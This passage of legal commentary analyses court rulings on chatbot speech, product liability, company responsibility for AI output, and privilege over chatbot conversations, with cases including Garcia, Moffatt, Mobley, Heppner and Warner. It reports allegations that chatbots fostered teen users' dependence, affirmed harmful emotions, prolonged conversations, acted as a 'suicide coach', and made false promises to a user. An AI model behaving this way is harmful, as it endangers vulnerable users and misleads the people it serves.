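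The argument about developers is also broader than the one the company made. If training and design are protected expression, then a claim about design may restrict speech too, and Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas is harder to maintain. Goldman makes this objection. But nearly all commercial software reflects its designers' choices, so a court would need a way to distinguish choices that communicate an idea from those that only make an app harder to stop using.

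An argument based on listeners' rights avoids the need to identify a speaker. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised Conway for suggesting that the answer "might be no" to whether a chatbot's words to people are speech. Goldman also thought that strings of words are obviously speech, and that the real question was who was speaking. But he was "extremely uncomfortable" with celebrating a listener's right when the listener was a child who had allegedly become addicted to the chatbot's output.

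The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. A government ban on criticism would punish a viewpoint, while Garcia sought compensation for a death, which she blamed partly on the lack of an age check. A court could recognise chatbot output as speech, strike down the ban, and still let some of her design claims continue. It would be harder for the court to allow her claims about what the chatbots wrote.

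A note by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025), contrasts the doubts in Conway's order with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested AI output could be expressive speech.

### Why no appeal court ruled

Defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal until the case ends. A trial judge can allow an earlier appeal on an important question of law if reasonable judges could disagree about the answer and settling it might shorten the case. Character Technologies asked for an early appeal in June 2025. According to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025), the company argued that the order might affect millions of Americans' ability to get information from AI.

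FIRE supported the request by pointing to *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit read Section 230 to give websites broad protection from suits over what their users post. Hundreds of courts later followed that early reading. FIRE welcomed the result in *Zeran*, but it feared that other courts could follow Conway's order in the same way without an appeals court having reviewed it.

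Garcia's side replied that the speech question might be important but would do little to resolve a case about negligence and wrongful death (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025). Conway declined to accept four outside briefs on the issue, which she considered unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025).

In July she refused the appeal as well. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two of her reasons. The case would continue even if the company won the appeal, and the Eleventh Circuit would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to decide whether the app's output was speech. FIRE had called this a question of "pure, abstract law", but Conway evidently thought it depended partly on facts about the app, which is further evidence that she had not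 ruled on chatbots in general.

The parties settled in January 2026. *When Chatbots Talk*, an online commentary by midwesterncitizen, describes the settlement as part of a package that also covered suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. Because the case ended without a final judgment, the company had nothing left to appeal. The settlement also meant that Conway would not hear evidence about how the chatbots worked or revisit the ruling she had qualified with the words "at this stage".

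Both sides gave something up. The company avoided a trial and the risk of an Eleventh Circuit ruling that would bind federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but it lost the chance to have the order overturned. Garcia's lawyers kept a favourable order that they can cite in other suits, but judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

The next large group of suits was against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Courthouse News, they alleged that ChatGPT had gone from helping with his homework to acting as his "suicide coach", and their claims included negligence, product liability and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) compared the suit with *Garcia* and reported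 that Conway had "rejected" the argument that the First Amendment protected chatbot output. She had rejected it only as a reason to dismiss the case at the start.

In November 2025 two groups that had brought Garcia's suit, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked for eight suits against OpenAI to proceed together in California. Their memorandum, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), mentions that they filed the earlier case against Character.AI but does not list Conway's order among its authorities. The lawyers were asking only for joint handling, so they had little need to cite her on speech or products. They did tell the court that there was "a paucity of appellate authority" for suits over harm from chatbots, which was one reason to avoid inconsistent rulings.

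The memorandum focuses on ChatGPT's design, blaming its persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, habit of affirming users' emotions and tendency to prolong conversations. Garcia (2025) had given the US Senate a very similar list about chatbots in September. Conway allowed claims of this kind to proceed as product claims, but that does not show that her order inspired these, since Garcia's complaint had made similar allegations before Conway ruled.

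On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved the request for 12 suits, including the Raines'. The Raines had opposed it and OpenAI had supported it. He found the suits complex and suitable for joint handling, and put them on hold until another judge took charge. The lawyers had proposed the title *ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation*, but the official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This could mislead someone looking for a precedent, because Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product. He also did not decide whether its output was speech.

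The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Garcia's former lawyers had filed three of them in October, as Tech Justice Law (2026) announced. One of them is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose father believes that ChatGPT's talk of ancient Greek ideas about the good life contributed to his death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that those ideas came up 32 times in three sessions. Separating design from ideas will be harder in such a claim than in one about a missing age check.

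If the California judge does turn to Conway's order, its two main parts will carry different weight. Her discussion of speech concerns the First Amendment, which also applies in California, but she did not decide whether the chatbot's output is speech. She did rule on the product question, but under Florida law. California also has closer decisions on that question, and Conway cited two of them. In one, a state trial judge thought Facebook was more like a service than a product. In the other, a federal judge allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media apps.

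In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg also let a federal suit against OpenAI continue over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Seeborg had to decide whether to wait for the related state cases, so citing his ruling as a defeat for OpenAI on free speech would over-read it.

The speech question has come up again in Florida, where a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that the suit should be dismissed because it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Conway's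 order could help her argue that it is too early to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but it would not help her prove that ChatGPT's replies were not speech.

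## Air Canada, Workday and a Chinese chatbot: who answers for what AI says and does

Because *Garcia* settled, no court decided whether Character Technologies had to pay for what its chatbots wrote. Three other disputes dealt more directly with who pays for what an AI system says or decides. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed. A judge in California let job applicants sue Workday, which sells software for screening applications. A court in Hangzhou dismissed a claim against a Chinese developer whose chatbot had generated a promise to pay a user.

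No decision-maker in these cases treated the software as a party that could be responsible. The claim that AI is not a person cannot explain why Air Canada had to pay and the Chinese developer did not, though it is a common explanation for rulings like these.

### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot's reply stated that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid full price in both directions and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused. One of its staff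 later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided it on written submissions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a term Moffatt had not used. To succeed, a claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers thought a business owes its customers a duty of care. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

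Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because he made two $10 mistakes adding up the fares.

In the best-known passage of the decision, Rivers answers an argument that Air Canada may not have made. He recorded that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and that it did not explain why. He then wrote, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The words "in effect" show that the separate-entity argument was his interpretation of the airline's position.

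The argument he recorded was bad anyway. Companies are normally liable for what their human agents and employees tell customers in the course of their work, so Air Canada gained nothing by putting the chatbot in the same category.

Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not submit them, so Rivers found that it had not proved this defence. Another airline that produced its terms might do better. Air Canada also did not explain how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not decide whether it generated its answers or selected them from a prepared list. The exchange took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

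### How a small claim became a rule about AI

The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court, or even its own members in later cases. A successful claimant can file the tribunal's order with the Provincial Court, where it has "the same force and effect" as one of that court's own orders. Filing helps the claimant collect the money but does not make the decision a precedent.

Five days after the Air Canada decision, the academic lawyer Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "rather superficially", in a message to a private law mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024) called it a milestone but also an incremental development, since the law already dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. Even that may overstate what was new, because nobody established that this chatbot was more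 than a pre-programmed tool.

Other writers gave the decision more authority than it has. GZERO Media, a news outlet, attributed it to "a Canadian court" and suggested that it could set a precedent making AI companies or their clients liable for the accuracy of chatbots' claims. Khan (2024) identified the tribunal correctly, but the article's headline, *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, called it a court. Business Law Today acknowledged that the decision did not come from a court, but called it a reminder that "companies remain liable for the actions of their AI tools", which is much broader than the finding that one airline was careless about one statement.

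GZERO Media also wrote that the airline had to "honor the promises" its chatbot made, and the title of Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* similarly describes the airline as honouring a refund policy. This wording is natural because the damages were roughly the discount Moffatt had expected. But a company has to keep a binding promise however careful it was, whereas a claim for negligent misrepresentation fails if the company took reasonable care or the customer lost nothing. Read alone, Rivers's statement that Air Canada is "responsible for all the information on its website" also sounds like a rule without exceptions, but in the next paragraph he finds that the airline was careless.

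*Moffatt* is reasonable persuasive authority for the narrower point that a business can be liable to a customer who relies on a careless statement about its prices, even if the statement comes from a chatbot.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none. He alleges that one employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

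The federal statutes Mobley relied on prohibit discrimination by an "employer," which they define to include "any agent of" an employer. Workday moved to dismiss, arguing that a software vendor was not covered. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims continue. She held that an outside company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated such a function to it.

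Lin rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged facts showing that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Her test excludes most software companies. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor is an email provider an agent because it delivers a rejection letter. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others.

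At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be liable as an agent.

Workday argued for the first time at that hearing that the statutes make employers liable for their agents but do not make the agents liable. Lin ruled that Workday had waived the argument, then explained why she would have rejected it anyway. The Ninth Circuit, whose holdings bind her, had ruled only that individual supervisors are not personally liable, so she relied on other appeals courts for the liability of outside companies.

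### The company is the agent

In *Mobley*, the employers are the principals, Workday is the alleged agent, and the software is the tool Workday allegedly uses to do the work. If the software were the agent, it would be an "employer" under the statutes, and the applicants would have a claim against something with no assets.

Lin concluded that Mobley had adequately alleged that "Workday is an agent of its client-employers". She rejected the idea that Workday could avoid liability because it screened applicants with software instead of staff. But some of her wording is easy to misread. She wrote that the statutes do not distinguish "between delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one", and she described employers as delegating hiring functions to Workday's "tools". Quoted alone, the first phrase could wrongly suggest that a US court has recognised AI agents as agents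 in law.

One of her precedents shows that the type of software matters little. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982), a company that administered pensions allegedly used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The appeals court treated the company, not the tables, as the employer's agent, and did not ask whether people or machines did the calculations.

Some law firms distinguish the company from its software. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) correctly names Workday as the possible agent, although its title could suggest that the applicants sued the tool. By Rivers's account, Air Canada confused the two when it listed its chatbot among its agents and representatives. In *Mobley*, the employers deployed the software, but the alleged agent is Workday, which supplied it. The case therefore does not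 support Bruce Schneier's remark that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them.

Writers have more often misreported how far the case has progressed. According to the headline of Workforce Bulletin's article on the 2024 order, the court ruled that a software vendor is subject to the three federal statutes. Lin had decided only that a vendor could be subject to them if the allegations about its conduct were true. In June 2026, ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that a judge had ruled that a class action "will be heard in court", but she had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

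### Mobley in late 2026

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. The standard at this stage is low, because the judge looks at the evidence more strictly after the parties exchange documents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law by people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). HR Dive reports that Workday had not challenged the allegation that it designed and controlled the tools from its California headquarters. But Workday argued that it could not be liable under the state's law if the employer using its software was not. Lin disagreed because in California an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory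 conduct, according to the law firm Duane Morris. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs asked her on 14 September to certify nationwide classes, which would let a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report based on the filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and Workday says there is no evidence that those features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs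 describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

These arguments bear on the allegation that kept the case alive in 2024. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its customers "maintain full control and human oversight". That would not help it much in ordinary agency law, since agents are supposed to act under their principals' control. It matters in *Mobley* because Lin asked what the employers had handed over to Workday. If recruiters made every decision themselves, the employers may not have delegated anything. But the complaint quotes Workday's website as advertising that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates, meaning processing them without a recruiter.

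Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figure of more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, which suggests how much is at stake. Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminated or that Workday was anyone's agent.

### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

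In June 2025 a Chinese user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. It generated false information about one of the university's campuses and kept repeating it when he objected. It then generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong. When Liang supplied details from the university's website, the chatbot generated an admission of error and advice to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

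The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. The court announced the result on 29 December 2025, and newspapers reported it in January. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the judgment was not public in February, so anyone citing the case was relying on summaries.

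Under Chinese civil law, the promise could bind the developer only if it was a declaration of intent, a statement by which someone means to take on a legal obligation. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a legal newspaper's report on the case, lists the court's four reasons for finding that it was not the developer's declaration:

1. AI is not a civil subject, the Chinese equivalent of a legal person. It therefore cannot be the developer's agent, representative or messenger.
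2. The developer had not used the model to set or communicate an intention of its own.
3. Social attitudes and business customs did not make it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. The developer had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in the same newspaper that the question was essentially whether AI is an independent civil subject. This view gives too much weight to the court's first reason. A parking machine is not a legal person either, but a driver who buys a ticket from it has a contract with the operator, who set the machine up to sell tickets. The other three reasons explain why Liang's case was different, and they depend on what the developer did and what Liang could reasonably believe. City News Service overstated the ruling when it reported that the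 court had held that a machine's output cannot be interpreted as a binding offer. A company that programs a chatbot to quote prices and take orders could lose on the second and fourth reasons.

Liang also claimed that the false information had harmed him. The court applied the ordinary rule in article 1165 of the Civil Code, which required him to show that the developer was at fault. It refused to apply strict product liability because it considered the chatbot a service. It also reasoned that such a service has no specific purpose by which to judge its quality, that its answers are not normally highly dangerous, that the developer cannot adequately predict or control them, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. Judge Conway in *Garcia* had treated a chatbot app as a product for some purposes, but under Florida law and in a case about a death.

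The court then said that reasonable care requires a developer to strictly prevent output that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. This developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault. Liang had not proved any loss either, and the court did not think the false information had materially affected his choice of university.

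Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons add that the court expected more of services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship. They consider it an open question what care a developer must take if false output leads to a user's death or mental harm.

### Does "AI is not a person" decide who pays?

The statement that a chatbot is not a person can support opposite results. Someone could argue from it, after *Moffatt*, that the company must answer for the chatbot or, after the Hangzhou ruling, that the chatbot's promise binds nobody. Neither conclusion follows without a further rule about when a company answers for its software.

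A company could still be liable for what its AI does if the AI were a legal person, just as employers can be liable for harm their employees cause at work. Even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, he would still have had to consider whether Air Canada was liable for what the chatbot told customers on its behalf.

Software's lack of legal status has a smaller effect. It prevents a claimant from collecting money from the software, and it ruled out any argument that the Chinese chatbot itself had made a binding promise. In *Mobley*, Lin did not need to discuss whether software is a person, because the defendant was a company.

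*Moffatt* and the Hangzhou case differ mostly in their facts. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own refund policy, which the airline knew and could easily have checked. Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university unconnected to its developer, and the developer could not have reviewed every possible answer. Moffatt bought two tickets because of the mistake, while Liang could not show any loss. The Chinese developer proved that it had taken precautions, but Air Canada offered no evidence about its chatbot. If those facts had been reversed, Air Canada would have had a good defence to negligence and Liang a much stronger claim.

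A later Chinese case supports this reading. The Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) describes a social media platform's suit against two companies over a service that generated recommendation posts for the platform. The court found that the companies had not taken reasonable care over how the tool worked or what it was for, and ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan. AI had the same legal status as in Liang's case, but here the companies were at fault.

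## Heppner and Warner: is talking to a chatbot like talking to a person?

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges each decided whether one side in a case could see what the other had typed to a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) in New York let prosecutors read 31 documents that a man charged with fraud had made with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) in Michigan refused to make a woman suing for employment discrimination hand over her ChatGPT material, writing that such programs "are tools, not persons".

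Both decisions depended mostly on whether a lawyer was involved in the work and who else could see it. But lawyers now cite those words as the reason for Patti's decision, and critics of Rakoff complain that he treated Claude as a person.

### Two protections for legal preparation

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it. A client who repeats the advice to a friend usually loses the privilege.

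Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness. Showing the notes to a friend does not normally end this protection, but the owner loses it by disclosing them to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get them. An opponent can also overcome the protection by showing substantial need and undue hardship, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's article *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026).

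### Heppner's 31 documents

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, but before his arrest, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defences. FBI agents seized the reports when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed both protections but conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

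Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train Claude on what users typed and disclose their data to others, including "governmental regulatory authorities".

Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of the exchanges, was a closer call, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Rakoff thought the question was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, its reply began "I'm not a lawyer".

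Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional who acts as a lawyer's agent. They had not, so the remark is dictum. Rakoff was only making a comparison, but someone could easily misread it as recognising software as a legal agent.

The work-product claim failed because of concessions by Heppner's lawyers. Under decisions of the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Rakoff, the doctrine protects material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and its purpose is to keep lawyers' thinking private. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers said that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he made them.

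### Patti's alternative grounds

Sohyon Warner was representing herself when her opponents demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti first denied the request because it was late. Her opponents had filed it on 23 December 2025, 18 days after the deadline for exchanging evidence, and had not shown a good reason for the delay.

He then gave alternative grounds. The federal civil rules generally protect what a party prepares for a lawsuit, and the material was irrelevant or not worth the burden of producing it. Even if the other side could otherwise have obtained it, it was work product, a protection that people without lawyers can also claim. Using ChatGPT had not waived that protection, because waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

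Patti cited several cases for that rule but none for the sentence about tools that follows it. He did not discuss ChatGPT's terms of service. He acknowledged that the programs may have "administrators somewhere in the background" but did not consider what they could see. Much of the rest of the passage quotes Warner's brief. Her opponents had no precedent for their theory either, only what Patti described as an article "posing rhetorical questions".

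Warner would have kept her protection even if ChatGPT were a person, because it was not her adversary. In a 1980 ruling that Patti cited, an appeals court said that voluntary disclosure to "a third person" is not enough by itself to waive work-product protection. So the remark about tools was unnecessary even to the alternative ground in which it appears.

Patti also refused to give Warner two internal investigation reports from the other side. He wrote that each party was trying to obtain the other's thought processes, and he protected both, although only one set of documents involved AI.

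### What a notebook would have changed

If Heppner had written the same reports by hand, they would still have lacked work-product protection under Rakoff's reasoning, because no lawyer had asked for them. Attorney-client privilege would have been easier to claim. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client makes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude.

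If Warner had used a notebook, it would have been work product, as her ChatGPT material was. She represented herself, and the civil rule expressly covers a party's own preparation. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, another law firm's note, reasonably describes the two cases as different outcomes on different facts under the same principles.

Judges already disagreed about whether to protect work that clients do without their lawyers. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a magistrate judge in Rakoff's own district had protected a woman's messages to a lawyer who later became her husband, whether or not he was acting as her lawyer at the time. Rakoff declined to follow that ruling. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) cites another civil case from the same district, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*, that reached the opposite conclusion from Rakoff's on work product.

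Rakoff also did not decide whether using Claude waives work-product protection, because he found that Heppner had no such protection to waive. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns that commentators have overstated the ruling by suggesting that AI use automatically waives legal privileges.

### Did Rakoff treat Claude as a person?

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, argued in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (April 2026) that Rakoff had "anthropomorphized" Claude. They think he should have asked whether the information was protected and, if so, whether putting it into software waived the protection. They argue that telling a third party matters because that person might testify, be forced to produce the information or choose to reveal it. Claude cannot testify or decide to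 betray a confidence, so they compare it to a word processor that stores documents online.

Rakoff had already addressed the word-processor comparison. He said that using such software does not make a document privileged, and that calling Claude ordinary software only weakens the claim of privilege, because every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". He took those words from Ira Robbins's online essay *Against an AI Privilege*, not from a court decision. His argument does not fully meet the objection, because a letter that a client types to a lawyer can be privileged even though the client has no trusting relationship with the word processor.

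The criticism is strongest on the question of purpose. Rakoff asked what advice Heppner wanted from Claude, which nobody would ask about a word processor, and he relied on Claude's own output about what it could provide. The criticism is weaker on confidentiality. Rakoff did write that Heppner had shared information with "Claude and Anthropic" as if with any other third party, but his point holds without Claude, because Anthropic is a legal person that received what Heppner typed and had reserved the right to pass it on.

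Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the ruling on other grounds. They note that researchers have extracted passages of training data from language models, so a later model might reproduce something distinctive that a user typed, though they concede that the risk may be very small. They also argue that chatbots do some of what a conversation partner does, because they generate new replies and some remember earlier sessions. They add that ruling out machines on the grounds that an interlocutor must be human assumes the answer. But the dictionary definition they quote describes an interlocutor as "a person".

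Their best argument is that the trial judge had to follow the Second Circuit, which more than 20 years earlier had limited work product to material prepared by or for lawyers. That argument doesn't depend on the nature of chatbots. But they misstate the result when they write that Heppner's use of Claude "waived" work-product protection.

### How "tools, not persons" became a holding

The trade news site eDiscovery Today quoted Patti's sentence within two weeks, in *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026). At that point the sentence still came after the rule about adversaries, as it does in his order.

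Five weeks later it appeared in another court's decision. Archie Morgan, representing himself in a discrimination suit in Colorado, did not want to tell his former employer which AI tool he was using. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that the civil rule could protect his work with AI. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case about a man who had a lawyer and acted without the lawyer. But she ordered Morgan to name any tool he had used on the employer's confidential documents, because he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy.

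On waiver, she cited *Warner* as finding that Warner had kept her protection "because" the programs are tools, not persons, and that the disclosure was "therefore" not to an adversary. Patti stated the rule about adversaries and began the next sentence, about the programs being tools, with "And", without saying that one point followed from the other.

Her reasoning did not depend on the phrase. She wrote that AI use "technically discloses information to a third party" but that an adversary is very unlikely to get that information without a court order. She compared chatbots to email, which also passes through a company's servers, and thought chatbot users had an even better case for privacy because chatbots "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to confide in them. So she relied partly on chatbots' resemblance to people. On this point she does disagree with Rakoff, who thought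 Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

But she also barred both sides from putting confidential documents into AI tools unless a contract forbade the provider to train on them or disclose them unnecessarily. She expected this to rule out most free and cheap tools. Calling ChatGPT a tool does not settle whether it is safe to use, because tools can leak secrets too.

Law firms then presented the phrase as a rule. In April, Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker Of Court Rulings On Legal Privilege And Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) listed "ChatGPT is a tool, not a person" under "Relevant Holding". In June, Langan and his co-authors described *Morgan* as citing *Warner* "for the proposition that" AI programs are tools, not persons. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* went further, stating that both courts had held that AI tools are "instruments, not third parties".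 Patti did not say that, and Dominguez Braswell said nearly the opposite about where the information goes.

Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation* is more careful, since it mentions that Patti also found the request untimely. But it still presents the phrase as the reason he rejected waiver.

Like the "AI is a tool" reading of *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the phrase now sounds like a ruling on the legal status of AI. Nobody in *Warner* had claimed that ChatGPT was a person, so Patti did not have to decide whether it was. His order is reasonable persuasive authority for the narrower point that people who use ChatGPT to prepare their own civil cases do not have to give that work to the other side just because they used it.

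### What later courts relied on

Later judges have mostly reached Patti's result through the work-product rule. In *Assini v. Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a New York State trial judge cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented man's ChatGPT records. She found *Morgan* persuasive and quoted its reference to *Warner*, but did not repeat the phrase.

The day before, a Texas judge had protected the ChatGPT conversations of a party's principal, who was neither a lawyer nor representing himself, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) groups his ruling with those of the two federal courts that had found no waiver. According to Spencer Fane, the judge set *Heppner* aside because the Texas rule expressly covers material that a party prepares. He also ordered disclosure of the evidence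 that the user had shared with ChatGPT. The Texas Lawbook cautions that the ruling was a non-final minute entry, so it shows the court's approach but does not settle the question.

The wording of each work-product rule explains *Tate Group* better than the popular view that the critical distinction is whether the user is both party and advocate. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* argues for that view and lists *Tate Group* among the cases that fit it.

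In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to produce the prompts that its expert witness had used to choose documents for her report. The AI was a tool there, just as it was in *Warner*, but opponents are entitled to examine an expert's methods. The order was on hold in July while a district judge considered an objection.

No appeal court had ruled on these questions by late July 2026. Baker Donelson counted at least eight opinions in about four months, all from trial judges or magistrates. An appeal court could settle much of the disagreement by deciding when a client's own preparation counts as work product, without deciding whether a chatbot is more like a person or a word processor.

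## Ross, Bartz and Kadrey: copyright suits and the claim that AI learns like a person

Authors and publishers have sued many AI companies for copying their work to train models. These suits concern what a company may copy to build a machine, a different question from the one in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which was who can be the author of a machine's output. The parties and their supporters have argued over whether training resembles the way people learn to read and write. In June 2025 two judges of the same California court disagreed about that comparison, but both ruled that the training in their cases was fair use. Fifteen months later an appeals court ruled against the company Ross Intelligence, and some news outlets ran headlines saying that AI training is not fair use.

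Fair use is a defence that lets someone copy a protected work without permission, for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research. The copier has to prove it. Under the Copyright Act, a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the market for it. Copying is more likely to be fair if it serves a new purpose, which judges call transformative, and less likely if it gives people a substitute for the original. The outcome depends heavily on the facts of each case, so a ruling about one company's training may not apply to another's.

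### Bartz v. Anthropic: readers and schoolchildren

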